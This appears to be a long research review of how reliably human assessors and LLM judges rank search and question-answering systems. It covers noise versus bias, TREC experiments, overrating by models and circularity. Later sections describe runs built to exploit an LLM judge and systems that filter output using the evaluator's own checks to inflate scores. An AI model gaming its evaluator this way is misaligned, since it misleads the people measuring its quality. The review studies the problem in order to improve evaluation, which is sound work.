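The order of systems can stay the same even in this case, because a document gets a high combined rank when many runs retrieve it. If a second assessor judges it relevant, all those runs gain together and their order stays much the same. Runs that did not retrieve it lose ground.

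Evidence from graded labels further weakens the borderline explanation. Demeester and Develder (2015) cite an earlier finding by Demeester and colleagues that assessors who use graded labels disagree especially strongly about the top levels of relevance. Measures such as nDCG give the most credit for those levels.

### Noise and bias

A simple model shows when averaging is enough. Suppose that system A is better than system B, in the sense that the people who had the information needs would give it a mean score higher by some gap. The assessors actually available measure

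measured difference = true gap + bias + noise

The noise comes from quirks that differ from topic to topic. If it is independent across topics and has standard deviation s on each, averaging over n topics reduces the standard deviation to s / √n. The bias has the same direction on every topic, so averaging doesn't reduce it. For example, assessors in a hurry may recognise an answer only when it repeats the words of the query. A system that is good at finding paraphrases then loses a little on many topics. General strictness, like Ben's in the earlier example, doesn't necessarily cause this kind of bias.

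As an illustration, suppose there are 50 topics and the noise is 0.08 per topic. The noise in the average is then 0.08 / √50 = 0.0113. A true gap of 0.03 is 2.65 times that, so if the noise is normally distributed, the assessors put the wrong system first about 0.4 percent of the time. A gap of 0.005 is 0.44 times the noise, and they put the wrong system first about a third of the time. If a bias of −0.04 is added to the gap of 0.03, the measured difference is centred on −0.01, and the assessors will usually prefer B, the worse system.

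| True gap | Bias | Wrong order with 50 topics | With 200 topics | With 800 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | none | 0.4% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.005 | none | 33% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.03 | −0.04 | 81% | 96% | 99.98% |

With the small gap, adding topics lowers the risk of a wrong order, but slowly. It takes about 700 topics to bring the risk down to 5 percent, and a typical TREC test has a few tens. With the bias, adding topics does harm, because assessors then agree more consistently on the wrong order.

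Independence is a strong assumption, because one person often judges several topics and applies the same habits to each. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the example comes from such habits, and ten assessors judge five topics each. The noise in the average rises from 0.011 to 0.016, and the chance that the assessors reverse the 0.03 gap rises from 0.4 percent to about 3 percent. So the number of assessors matters as well as the number of topics. If one assessor judges everything, as when a single LLM judge labels a whole collection, the habits don't average out and act as a bias.

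Voorhees's procedure measures the noise but can't detect a bias that all three assessors share, because every mixture of their labels contains that bias. In the bottom row of the table, with 800 topics, the swap probability would be about 0.0002, so the comparison would seem settled even though the worse system ranked first.

### Errors that favour one system

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* separates the two kinds of error quite well with a simulation. To imitate the second TREC-4 assessor, it changed some of the first assessor's labels and repeated this 1,000 times. One method changed labels at random, matching the second assessor's actual disagreement rates on each topic. Many scores fell to half or less of those produced by the second assessor's own labels. But all the runs lost similar amounts, so the simulated rankings had a mean tau of 0.919 with the second assessor's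 ranking.

The other method also used how high the runs had ranked each document. Its scores were much more realistic, with a typical error of 0.015 instead of 0.114, yet tau fell to 0.867. The changed labels now depended on what the runs had retrieved. Runs that resembled the others gained because their documents had high combined ranks, while unusual runs, such as those people had built by hand, lost. Labels can therefore be closer to a real person's on average and still give a worse ranking. The bias toward similar runs comes from the simulation, so it doesn't prove that real assessors prefer conventional systems.

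Random labels are the extreme case of disagreement. In a 2001 experiment, Soboroff and colleagues picked documents from the pool at random and called them relevant. The resulting system ranking still correlated moderately with the official one. But Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) reports that the best TREC-8 systems looked like the worst. A system may be the best partly because it finds relevant documents that the others miss, and random labels give it no special credit for those. The correlation alone doesn't show that the evaluation failed for the systems people most wanted to compare.

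Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, studied errors like those of careless or badly instructed assessors. They used the methods of TREC's Million Query track, which had many topics with few judgments each and so should resist noise well. They found that averages were robust but that systematic errors could greatly change the order of systems. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports that simulated "conservative" assessors, who accept too little, left rankings stable, while "liberal" ones, who accept too much, disrupted them.

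The difference probably has to do with how few documents in a pool are relevant. If 80 of 1,000 pooled documents are relevant, roughly the proportion in TREC-4, a conservative assessor who misses a quarter of them accepts 60, all correctly. A liberal assessor who finds all 80 but also accepts a tenth of the other 920 adds 92 mistakes. More than half of the documents this assessor labels relevant are then not relevant, and systems that retrieve superficially similar text get credit for them. An error rate of 10 percent on non-relevant documents therefore does more damage than one of 25 percent on relevant documents.

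*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known test with real assessors. It compared "gold" judges, who were experts in the task and had created the topics, with "silver" judges, who had the expertise but hadn't created the topics, and "bronze" judges, who had neither. Agreement between the groups was low. The differences in system scores and rankings were small but consistent, and Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be an adequate substitute for experts. The consistency is worrying because, in terms of the model, a small difference that keeps its direction is a bias, and hiring more bronze judges would measure it more precisely without reducing it.

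Voorhees's other assessors also hadn't written the topics, but they were TREC assessors with the same training as the people who had, and they read full topic descriptions. Her experiment therefore covers replacing one trained assessor with another, but not replacing an expert with whoever is available.

Comparisons between runs that involve a lot of human work need particular care, because they partly measure whose interpretation of the request the assessor prefers. A team that spends weeks deciding what a request covers builds that interpretation into its run, so it gains or loses on many documents at once depending on whether the assessor agrees. In the interactive task of TREC's Legal Track, the corrections that followed participants' appeals greatly changed the relative scores.

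### A modern collection

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's procedure on TREC Deep Learning 2019 with their eight academics to see whether its result holds for short passages, bare queries and graded labels. They scored systems by nDCG@10, which is nDCG over the first ten results.

When Parry and colleagues mixed the original labels with the new ones, as Voorhees had done, mean tau with the official ranking was 0.897. With only the new assessors' labels, it was 0.879. About 5 and 6 percent of system pairs, respectively, were in a different order, compared with 3 percent on TREC-4. Both tau values are slightly below the usual threshold of 0.9. They still regard the rankings as stable, which seems fair for the ranking as a whole given how little the assessors agreed on individual passages.

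Rankings are less stable among the top systems. Parry and colleagues drew 10,000 mixed judgment sets and plotted each pair of systems' probability of swapping order against their difference in nDCG. Some pairs swapped often despite large differences, which Voorhees's account says should not happen. The clearest cases compared a ranker that uses a large language model with a smaller neural ranker. Older systems that match words kept their places almost exactly.

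Some systems also tended to move in one direction under the new labels. GPT-4o fell significantly in the ranking when it reordered results from BM25, a standard word-matching method, but was more stable when a neural system supplied the initial results. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to imitate the rankings of larger ones, often moved up.

Parry and colleagues suspect that heavy reuse of the collection is part of the reason. Researchers have tested hundreds of systems on these 43 topics, kept the designs that scored well and trained new models on the output of old ones. Systems may therefore have adapted to one assessor's idea of what "is cdg airport in main paris" means. A new assessor with a different idea would then give them systematically lower scores. In the model's terms, one person's quirks are noise when the collection is new, and reuse turns them into a bias toward the systems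 that have learned them.

The data don't show whether reuse is to blame. For GPT-4o, Parry and colleagues prefer another explanation, that models which reorder a whole list are sensitive to the order in which they receive it. RankZephyr's training was meant to reduce that sensitivity, which fits its better results. A more direct test for adaptation would compare systems designed before and after 2019 under the old and new labels. If reuse is to blame, the later systems, including those that don't use large language models, should lose more under the new labels.

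### The human ceiling

Parry and colleagues also estimated how high a system could sensibly score on this collection by treating their new assessors as search systems. For each topic, they ranked the passages by the new assessors' grades and scored this ranking against the original labels. The nDCG@10 was 0.81 when they used the average of the new grades, 0.76 when they used the lower of two differing grades, and 0.79 when they used the higher one.

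A perfect nDCG@10 score is 1, but people who had read the passages carefully scored well below that because they disagreed with the original assessor. Voorhees had made the same point about the older collections, where people also cannot reach the theoretical maximum for precision and recall. The best systems that Parry and colleagues considered scored between 0.78 and 0.80 when they started from good initial results, and nDCG@10 could no longer be used to distinguish them from people on this collection.

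Parry and colleagues suggest that scores above 0.81 may indicate overfitting, meaning that a system has learned the labels of this particular test instead of getting better at search. This threshold is approximate. Its margin of error is about 0.05 in each direction, and it depends on these eight people and how their grades were combined. A system could in principle also exceed it through real improvement, by predicting what most readers would want better than two individual academics do. But the original labels can't be used to distinguish real improvement from closer imitation of the original assessor. Someone who reports a rise from 0.80 to 0.84 would need fresh labels from other people to show that the system had improved.

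The ceiling applies to the top of the list. The first 100 results in the assessors' combined rankings contained 86 percent of the relevant passages, while those from the strong systems contained 67 to 69 percent, even after Parry and colleagues removed all passages that the new assessors hadn't judged. A collection can therefore stop being useful for testing the first ten results and still be useful for testing whether systems find all the relevant passages.

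### A stable ranking can be wrong

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether another assessor would produce the same ranking. Validity is whether the ranking reflects what the evaluation is supposed to measure. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps, one between a system and the evaluation, and another between the evaluation and what searchers really want. A better score closes the first gap but gives no information about the second.

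Their example is the early TREC Web Track, where several teams tried to improve their systems by using the links between pages as a clue to which pages were worth returning. The teams concluded that links at best didn't help and more likely made results worse. Links are in fact extremely useful in web search, but TREC's tasks and relevance criteria did not represent the way people use the web.

This could happen when assessors are told to accept any page about the topic. Someone who types an airline's name into a search engine usually wants the airline's own site, and the many links to that site help to identify it. But if a news report on the airline counts just as much as its home page, using links no longer gives an advantage.

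More assessors would not have revealed the mistake, because the bias was in the definition of the task and every assessor shared it. Assessors following the same instructions on the same topics could have disagreed about hundreds of pages and still placed the systems without links at the top, with a tau between their rankings well above 0.9.

A low tau doesn't show which evaluation is wrong either. If students and experts rank systems differently, at least one ranking is wrong, but tau is the same whichever it is. Researchers have to check each evaluation against something closer to the target, as Thomas and colleagues argue. Thomas and colleagues recommend labels from people who have the expertise and the actual information need, following the "gold" standard of Bailey and colleagues. Once an evaluation passes this check, agreement with it is evidence for other evaluations.

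Such labels are expensive. Soboroff, cited by Thomas and colleagues, reports that a single TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks, typically for a few tens of queries. The labels would have exposed the Web Track's mistake only if the queries had come from real web searches. An expert's honest judgments of pages for a request that hardly anyone would make are valid for that request, but the resulting ranking of web search engines can still be wrong.

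## Can language models replace human relevance assessors?

A language model can already replace a human assessor to rank a broad mix of search systems. It is less reliable for distinguishing between the best systems, and its judgments can be badly misleading when those systems include the same model that is judging them.

### How an LLM judge works

The best-known LLM judge of relevance is UMBRELA, an open-source version of a method that Microsoft developed for Bing. A program sends a language model one query and one passage at a time, together with the definitions of four grades. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query and 1 if it is related but contains no part of an answer. It gets 2 if it contains an answer that may be unclear or buried in other text, and 3 if it is dedicated to the query and answers it. The prompt also includes instructions to consider what the searcher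 probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is. The model returns only the grade, and the program stores it as the passage's label. Scoring then works the same way as it does with human labels.

Because a language model judges each passage separately, its standard can't drift during a long session, as a human assessor's may. But any tendencies in its judgments carry over to every topic.

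Researchers proposed using language models to judge relevance soon after the release of ChatGPT. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, described arrangements with varying degrees of human involvement and ran a pilot experiment. They relabelled the runs of a 2021 TREC task with GPT-3.5. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, report that the resulting system ranking had a tau of 0.86 with the official one. Faggioli and colleagues still argued against giving up human assessors, mainly because search systems serve people and "LLMs are not people". Bing had already been using language models alongside expert labellers since late 2022.

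### The case for replacement

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) tested UMBRELA with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 77 runs from 19 teams during TREC 2024. The topics were new queries from Bing's logs, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them in training. NIST's assessors judged 27 topics in the traditional way, and UMBRELA judged the same passages.

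| Measure | Tau between the two rankings of runs | Average tau on a single topic |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

On a single topic, the assessor and the model often ranked the runs quite differently, but averaging over topics removed much of the difference. For nDCG@20, tau was 0.77 on average with nine topics, 0.81 with 18 and 0.89 with all 27, as one would expect if most of the disagreement were noise that differs from topic to topic.

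Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace manual judgments for ranking runs. On other topics, they tried two ways of splitting the work between UMBRELA and human assessors. In one, UMBRELA discarded the passages it graded 0 before the assessors saw the rest. In the other, called post-editing, the assessors also saw UMBRELA's grades and could correct them. Both methods cut the assessors' pools by about 40 percent, but the human effort did not visibly improve the rankings. Each method covered different topics, so a small improvement would have been hard to see.

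No second person judged the 27 topics, so the study can't show whether a human replacement would have done better than GPT-4o. The nearest comparison comes from Parry and colleagues, who had new human assessors judge an earlier TREC collection and got rankings with a tau of 0.88 to 0.90 against the official ranking. By that standard, GPT-4o's tau of 0.89 is about what one should expect from replacing one person with another.

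TREC repeated the comparison in 2025 with longer topics of two or three sentences, which the organisers split into parts such as "athlete compensation issues" (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Grades ran from 0 to 4, and a document had to cover at least four parts to earn a 4. The LLM judge was an ensemble of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS. For the 46 runs scored on 22 topics, the published nDCG@30 scores give a tau of 0.92 between the ensemble's ranking and NIST's. Both rankings have the same two runs in first and second place.

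The other argument for using language models is that they cost less and can judge more topics. In 2024, NIST's assessors judged fewer than 100 of the 301 topics across all methods, while UMBRELA judged all of them. Prices have since fallen. Figures in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) imply that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from late 2026, can grade 200 to 350 documents for less than 50 cents.

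### Similar rankings from different labels

TREC 2025 also had a task in which teams submitted relevance labels instead of search results. The best submissions gave the same grade as NIST's assessors for only 30 to 34 percent of documents. GPT-OSS 120B came first with 34 percent and a Cohen's kappa of 0.21. The organisers' ensemble, apparently the one used for the rankings above or a similar one, reached 27 percent and a kappa of 0.18.

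This is compatible with a tau of 0.92. With five grades, a 3 in place of a 4 counts as a full disagreement, although it hardly changes a system's score. A judge that graded every document one step too high would never agree with the assessor, yet it would rank systems by average grade in the same order. Less consistent errors partly cancel out over hundreds of documents and 22 topics. The runs also differed greatly in quality, with nDCG@30 scores from 0.26 to 0.69 under NIST's labels, so most pairs were easy to order.

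Agichtein and colleagues show that even crude labels may produce a high tau. As a baseline, they graded passages only by how similar their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were to the query's. On two TREC collections, these labels agreed poorly with NIST's but treated the runs fairly evenly, and ranking the runs by them gave a tau above 0.85. Labels based on the word-matching method BM25 gave a negative tau because they favoured BM25-like runs by crediting whatever those runs had retrieved.

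The low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the models judged poorly. Parry and colleagues found kappas between 0.11 and 0.27 among people using four grades, so the models' kappa of 0.21 with five grades may be close to what a second person would achieve, though TREC 2025 didn't measure this.

### The podcast study

LLM judges have done much worse on one collection. In *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) had five models re-judge more than 18,000 pairs of a topic and a two-minute podcast segment. TREC's assessors had judged the same pairs in 2020 and 2021, with 50 topics each year.

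| LLM judge | Tau with TREC's ranking, 2020 | Tau with TREC's ranking, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Small | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

In 2021, the system that ranked first under the labels of TREC's assessors fell four to six places under the models' labels, and the 15th-place system moved into the top five. Either the assessors' labels were worse that year or all five models made similar mistakes. The assessors could listen to the audio and read the text around each segment, which may explain some of the disagreement, but they could do so in both years.

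When the models disagreed sharply with the assessor, they usually gave the higher grade. In 2021, 11.4 percent of all pairs got a 0 from the assessor but a 2 or higher from all five models. In 2020 the figure was 2.5 percent. The reverse, a 2 or 3 from the assessor and a 0 from the models, happened in only 39 cases over both years.

To find out whether the assessor or the majority of the models was right, Mansour and colleagues had three retrieval experts judge 22 pairs, drawn at random from the 826 on which the two differed by more than two grades. The experts agreed with the models. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.71 and 0.86 for each expert with the models, and between −0.55 and −0.77 for each expert with TREC's assessors. Mansour and colleagues suggest that many LLMs may be more reliable than one human.

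The experiment can't establish that, because it left out the smaller disagreements. Suppose the two sides differ drastically on 45 of 1,000 passages, differ mildly on 400 and agree on 555. The experts back the models on 40 of the 45 drastic cases but back the assessor on 240 of the 400 mild ones. The assessor is then right in 245 disagreements and the models in 200, even though the models were right in almost 90 percent of the drastic cases. Re-judging a random sample of all disagreements would reveal this, but not how accurate either side is, since both can make the same mistake and nobody re-judges the passages on which they agree.

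Selecting extreme disagreements also puts the human assessor at a disadvantage, because one slip by the assessor is enough to create such a disagreement, while a slip by one of the five models is outvoted. The sample will therefore contain many human slips and few by individual models.

The negative alphas also follow largely from the selection. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If one side gave a 0 and the other a 3 on each of the 22 pairs, observed disagreement would be 100 percent. Half of the 44 labels would be 0 and half would be 3, so two labels drawn at random would differ 51 percent of the time. Alpha would then be 1 − 1/0.512 = −0.95, regardless of which side was right. Mansour and colleagues report −0.76 between the models and the assessors, so some of their pairs were probably slightly less extreme. An expert who nearly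 always agrees with one side of such a sample must get a negative alpha with the other.

The experts' verdicts suggest that many of the assessors' extreme labels were mistakes. Since one kind of extreme disagreement was much more common in 2021, faulty human labels may account for part of that year's low tau. Experts could have estimated how much by judging a random sample of all the pairs without knowing either side's labels.

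### Overrating

LLM judges tend to give higher grades than people. In the TREC 2024 study, NIST's assessors graded an average of 172 passages per topic as 0, while UMBRELA did so for 108 from the same pools. The assessors agreed with 263 of the roughly 890 top grades UMBRELA gave. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a page on recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor rejected the page.

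Sometimes the assessor was at fault. For a question about Marius's reforms in the Roman Empire, UMBRELA recognised him in a list of clues that never named him, while the assessor judged the passage non-relevant. For "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European heritage, and UMBRELA gave it a 0.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined overrating in four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using passages from TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020. On a four-grade scale, the models graded 45 to 67 percent of passages higher than the human assessor did and only 5 to 12 percent lower. Part of this imbalance comes from the scale, because a passage a person graded 0 can be overrated but not underrated. The models were about as confident when wrong as when right, so their confidence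 can't be used to identify doubtful labels.

Yu and colleagues took passages that both people and models considered non-relevant and added one sentence at the beginning. When the sentence was just the query, such as "do goldfish grow", Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were much less affected. When the sentence answered the query without using its words, most models gave a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. The models therefore gave too much credit for matching words and too little for answers worded differently.

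Grading too generously overall may leave the ranking of systems intact, as in the TREC 2024 study, but simulated assessors who accepted too much disrupted rankings. Overrating documents that contain the query's words is worse because it favours a particular kind of system. In the podcast study, labels from Mistral Small moved a BM25 baseline from 18th to 9th place for 2021. Mansour and colleagues suspect that LLM judges favour word-matching systems, but say that this needs more research.

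Results from small models released in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about the best current ones. Agichtein and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on seven TREC collections. On a sample from TREC Deep Learning 2022, its grades differed from NIST's labels by two or more for at most 7.7 percent of passages. It still graded too high on the 2021 collection, even when the prompt included examples of the assessor's own labels. It can also still overrate a passage that shares words with the query. For the query "what is the name of a baby nurse", it gave a 2 to a passage explaining that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse".

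On the five Deep Learning collections, where topics are bare queries, including 64 labelled passages per topic in the prompt raised Sonnet's agreement with NIST by 0.10 to 0.15 in Krippendorff's alpha. On the two collections whose topics come with a narrative, the same number of labels raised it by only about 0.01. This is probably because the narrative already describes what counts as relevant, while a bare query gives little indication of how the assessor judged relevance. The two collections with narratives also have longer documents and fewer relevance grades, which could contribute to the difference.

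If that explanation is right, some of the gap comes from missing information. A stronger model alone won't close that part, but better topic descriptions might. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports mixed results from adding context to the original topics. In one comparison, GPT-OSS 120B reached a kappa of 0.46 with the added context, significantly better than with the original topic alone. In another, the original TREC topics already gave kappas of 0.56 to 0.60, and the added context didn't improve them.

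### Telling the best systems apart

Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, so Clarke and Dietz recalculated the TREC 2024 results. UMBRELA's tau with the human ranking was 0.89 for all runs and about 0.85 for the top 60, but only 0.51 for the top 20. The top run in UMBRELA's ranking was fifth in the human ranking, and the top run in the human ranking was sixth in UMBRELA's.

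The TREC 2025 scores show a similar decline with the ensemble, though it starts later. Tau is 0.81 among the top 20 runs and 0.51 among the top ten. The ensemble reversed 11 of the 45 pairs in the top ten, but six of those reversals are among four runs whose scores under NIST's labels are within 0.003 of one another, too close to be sure of the right order.

A low tau among the top systems is therefore partly unavoidable. Parry and colleagues saw frequent swaps among top systems with human assessors too. Blaming the LLM judge would require evidence that a second human assessor preserves the order of the same top runs better, and neither TREC comparison included one.

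Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, looked at statistical significance, which researchers use to decide whether one system is really better than another. They used GPT-4's labels for TREC Deep Learning 2019 to 2023. Among pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human labels, 54 to 94 percent differed significantly under GPT-4's labels, depending on the year and the measure. Much of this was because GPT-4 had judged more topics, and smaller differences become significant with more topics. With equal numbers of topics, the share fell to between 36 and 72 percent.

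GPT-4 and the human assessors judged entirely different topics. Two systems can differ on one set of topics and perform equally on another, even if the same person judges both sets. To measure this effect, Otero and colleagues would have needed to split the human-judged topics in half and count how often the two halves disagreed. Without that comparison, the figures don't show how many of the apparent false alarms come from GPT-4's labels.

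Newer models haven't removed the problem. Agichtein and colleagues found that every automatic method they compared, including the judges based on Claude Sonnet 5.5, was less reliable on NIST's ten highest-ranked runs than on all runs. Outside retrieval, *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM evaluators agree poorly with people whenever the models being compared perform similarly.

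How well LLM labels work also depends on the evaluation measure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that, on Brazilian Portuguese collections, LLM labels preserved the ranking of systems for nDCG and for a measure based on the first relevant result, but not for precision and recall over the top ten results.

### Errors that models share

Combining the votes of several models fixes these problems only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In the podcast study, five models from five developers all contradicted the assessor in the same direction on more than a thousand segments from 2021.

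When models agree, they may all be right or they may share a bias from similar training data, and the labels alone don't show which. So five models that agree are weaker evidence than five independent opinions, and a majority vote keeps any bias that most of the models share. In the TREC 2025 labelling task, the organisers' ensemble matched the assessors less often than GPT-OSS 120B did alone.

A bias that LLM judges share with the systems they evaluate would be a particular problem. Clarke and Dietz cite an experiment by Balog and colleagues in which LLM judges clearly favoured search systems that use language models to rank documents. According to Yu and colleagues, the same research found no general preference for text written by language models. The judges may therefore favour rankers that assess relevance in a similar way to them, which can happen even if people wrote every document.

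Human assessors share biases too, especially when they follow the same instructions. But an evaluator can recruit assessors from other backgrounds, whereas the leading language models are trained on much the same material.

### Systems that contain their own judge

A program that grades passages for relevance, such as UMBRELA, can also sort them. Anyone can grade a system's results with UMBRELA and move the highest-graded passages to the top. If UMBRELA then evaluates the system, it is scoring a ranking based on its own grades. This is circularity, which means scoring a system with the same signal, or nearly the same signal, that it was built to optimize.

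Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo showed the risk at TREC 2024 by submitting a run designed to exploit an LLM judge. They pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them and then compared the best ones in pairs. They didn't use UMBRELA's exact prompt. The run came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human assessors' labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They re-sorted all the submitted runs by UMBRELA's labels and scored them again, once with those labels and once with the human ones.

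| Runs compared | Tau for the original runs | Tau after re-sorting by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-sorted runs, tau was −0.40, so the two evaluations ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's judgments but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judgments.

The simulation is a worst case, since the systems had access to the same labels that were later used to score them. Sorting every run the same way also makes the runs more alike, which would lower tau with any assessor. The inflated scores are harder to discount, and a team that saw only the 0.95 would think it had almost solved the task.

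Re-sorting also improved most runs according to the human assessors. In another Waterloo submission, an LLM re-sorted the organisers' baseline run, which then rose from ninth to fourth place under human labels. Developers therefore have a good reason to build LLM judges into their systems even if they don't want to cheat.

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system that writes cited reports can gain from knowing how it will be evaluated. The evaluation used Llama 3.3 70B to check whether each citation supported its sentence and how many nuggets (short facts that a good answer should contain) the report covered. People had written the nuggets for all 19 report requests without help from a model.

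In one experiment, the system ran the evaluator's citation check on its draft and dropped every sentence that failed. Its citation score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 for short reports and from 0.81 to 0.93 for long ones. In another, the system received the secret nuggets (the facts a good answer should contain) in advance, and the share of nuggets it covered rose by 42 to 65 percent. Leaked nuggets are the more serious problem because language models can guess some of them without seeing them. Models would probably guess even more when a model proposed the nuggets and people only edited them.

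The reports with higher scores may also have been better. Dropping unsupported sentences is sensible, and a member of the team found the resulting citations more faithful. The team also compared two reports on one request, one from the plain system and one from a version with insider knowledge, and couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts.

Dietz and colleagues also report early results from TREC 2025. In a track with automatic evaluation, filtering with the evaluator's check raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a track where people checked the citations, different versions of the system scored from 0.59 to 0.80. They take this as proof that the automatic check has a weakness. The comparison is suggestive, but the two tracks had different tasks and scoring rules, so it doesn't isolate the effect of circularity. To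 do that, people and the automatic judge would have to check the same reports.

### Does a validated judge stay valid?

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) draws a more general argument from these findings. Researchers validate an LLM judge by comparing it with people on existing systems. If the comparison goes well, developers build the judge into their systems because it improves them. The next generation of systems then contains the judge, which makes the judge unreliable for evaluating them. The high tau was correct for the earlier systems but doesn't apply to the new ones.

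The obvious countermeasures are combining several judges, hiding the labels and varying the prompts, but Dietz argues that developers can build all of these into their systems too. The proposed solution is to collect fresh human labels on current systems in every round of evaluation and check the LLM judge against them.

Dietz asks for new human labels. A developer can run an LLM judge a million times while building a system, but can't do that with next year's assessor. Old human labels lack this advantage, because developers can train on them. Parry and colleagues suspect that systems have adapted to the labels of TREC Deep Learning 2019 after years of reuse.

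How quickly a validation expires is an open question. The TREC 2025 results show no sign of a sudden collapse in agreement between LLM and human rankings. The organisers classify the three best runs as pipelines with a generation step in the loop, so the leading systems already used language models, yet the ensemble's tau with the human ranking was still 0.92. One baseline run that sorted its results with a Qwen3 model came seventh under both the human and the LLM labels, even though another Qwen3 model was among the judges. However, Dietz's prediction concerns systems that contain a copy of the judge, and these systems may not have. To test it, teams would have to disclose which judges they used in development, so that organisers could see whether those runs gain more under the LLM's labels than under new human ones.

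## What changes when answers are judged instead of documents?

A relevance label belongs to a document, so evaluators can reuse it for any system that retrieves the document, including one built years later. But if 40 systems are asked how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade, they write 40 different answers, and the next system writes another. Voorhees and Tice point out in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* that answers have no equivalent of a document identifier, so a program can't look up whether an assessor has already judged one.

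Assessors also have to decide what a good answer contains. They can judge a document relevant without deciding which of its facts matter, so two people may agree on all the documents and still disagree about the answer.

### Short answers

TREC first faced this problem at TREC-8 in 1999, when it tested systems that answered factual questions with short pieces of text. Three assessors judged the responses to each question, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a response answered it. For example, one assessor may accept "the 1860s" as a date while another wants the exact year.

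To see how assessor disagreement affected the ranking of systems, Voorhees and Tice built alternative judgment sets by taking one assessor's labels for each question, much as Voorhees had done for documents. According to a NIST slide, the rankings from 1,000 such sets had a mean tau of 0.963 with one another and 0.956 with the ranking from adjudicated labels, which resolve the assessors' differences. Two of the 1,000 rankings typically ordered about 15 of roughly 820 pairs of systems differently. The corresponding tau for documents on TREC-4 was 0.938, so rankings based on short answers were at least as stable.

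### Which facts are vital?

A definition question such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" needs a longer answer, and two good answers may have few words in common. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees) describes a pilot with 25 such questions and eight systems, in which two assessors judged every answer in two ways. They first scored each answer as a whole from 0 to 10 for content and for organization. The two assessors' scores ranked four of the 28 pairs of systems in opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.71.

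Each assessor then wrote a list of nuggets for each question and marked some as vital, meaning a good answer must contain them. One list for Reeve had six nuggets, three of them vital, and one system's answer contained two of the vital ones, for a recall of 2/3. The final score combined recall with a penalty for length. With this method, the two assessors' rankings differed only in the order of two systems with almost equal scores, and tau rose to 0.93. The use of nuggets may not explain all of this increase, since much of the earlier disagreement came from different ways of marking organization.

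Later studies kept one assessor's list and asked other people only which nuggets were vital. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, had nine more assessors label every nugget from three years of TREC tests as vital or okay. An okay nugget is worth having but not essential. The mean tau between their rankings and the official one was 0.896 for 2003, 0.920 for 2004 and 0.884 for 2005. The nuggets and the decisions about which answers contained them stayed the same, so the differences between rankings came entirely from the vital and okay labels.

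The assessors largely agreed on some questions. For AARP, an American organization for older people, the ten assessors (including the original one) mostly considered its size and its minimum age of 50 vital, and hardly any considered its volunteers or product endorsements vital. They agreed less about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) shows nine sets of labels for six nuggets about it. None of the six was vital in all nine sets, and the one most often marked vital, that the couple married in St George's Chapel, was vital in six. The assessor who had written the list first marked the couple's long courtship as vital, but marked it as okay when labelling the same nuggets again later.

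The "vital" label matters a great deal when few of a question's nuggets have it. The question about the F16 fighter jet had only one vital nugget, that the first F16s were built in 1974. An answer without that fact scored zero, whatever else it explained. At TREC 2004, the median score was zero on 41 of 64 questions. Lin and Demner-Fushman note that so many zeros can make an evaluation look more stable than it is, because studies of stability depend on differences between scores.

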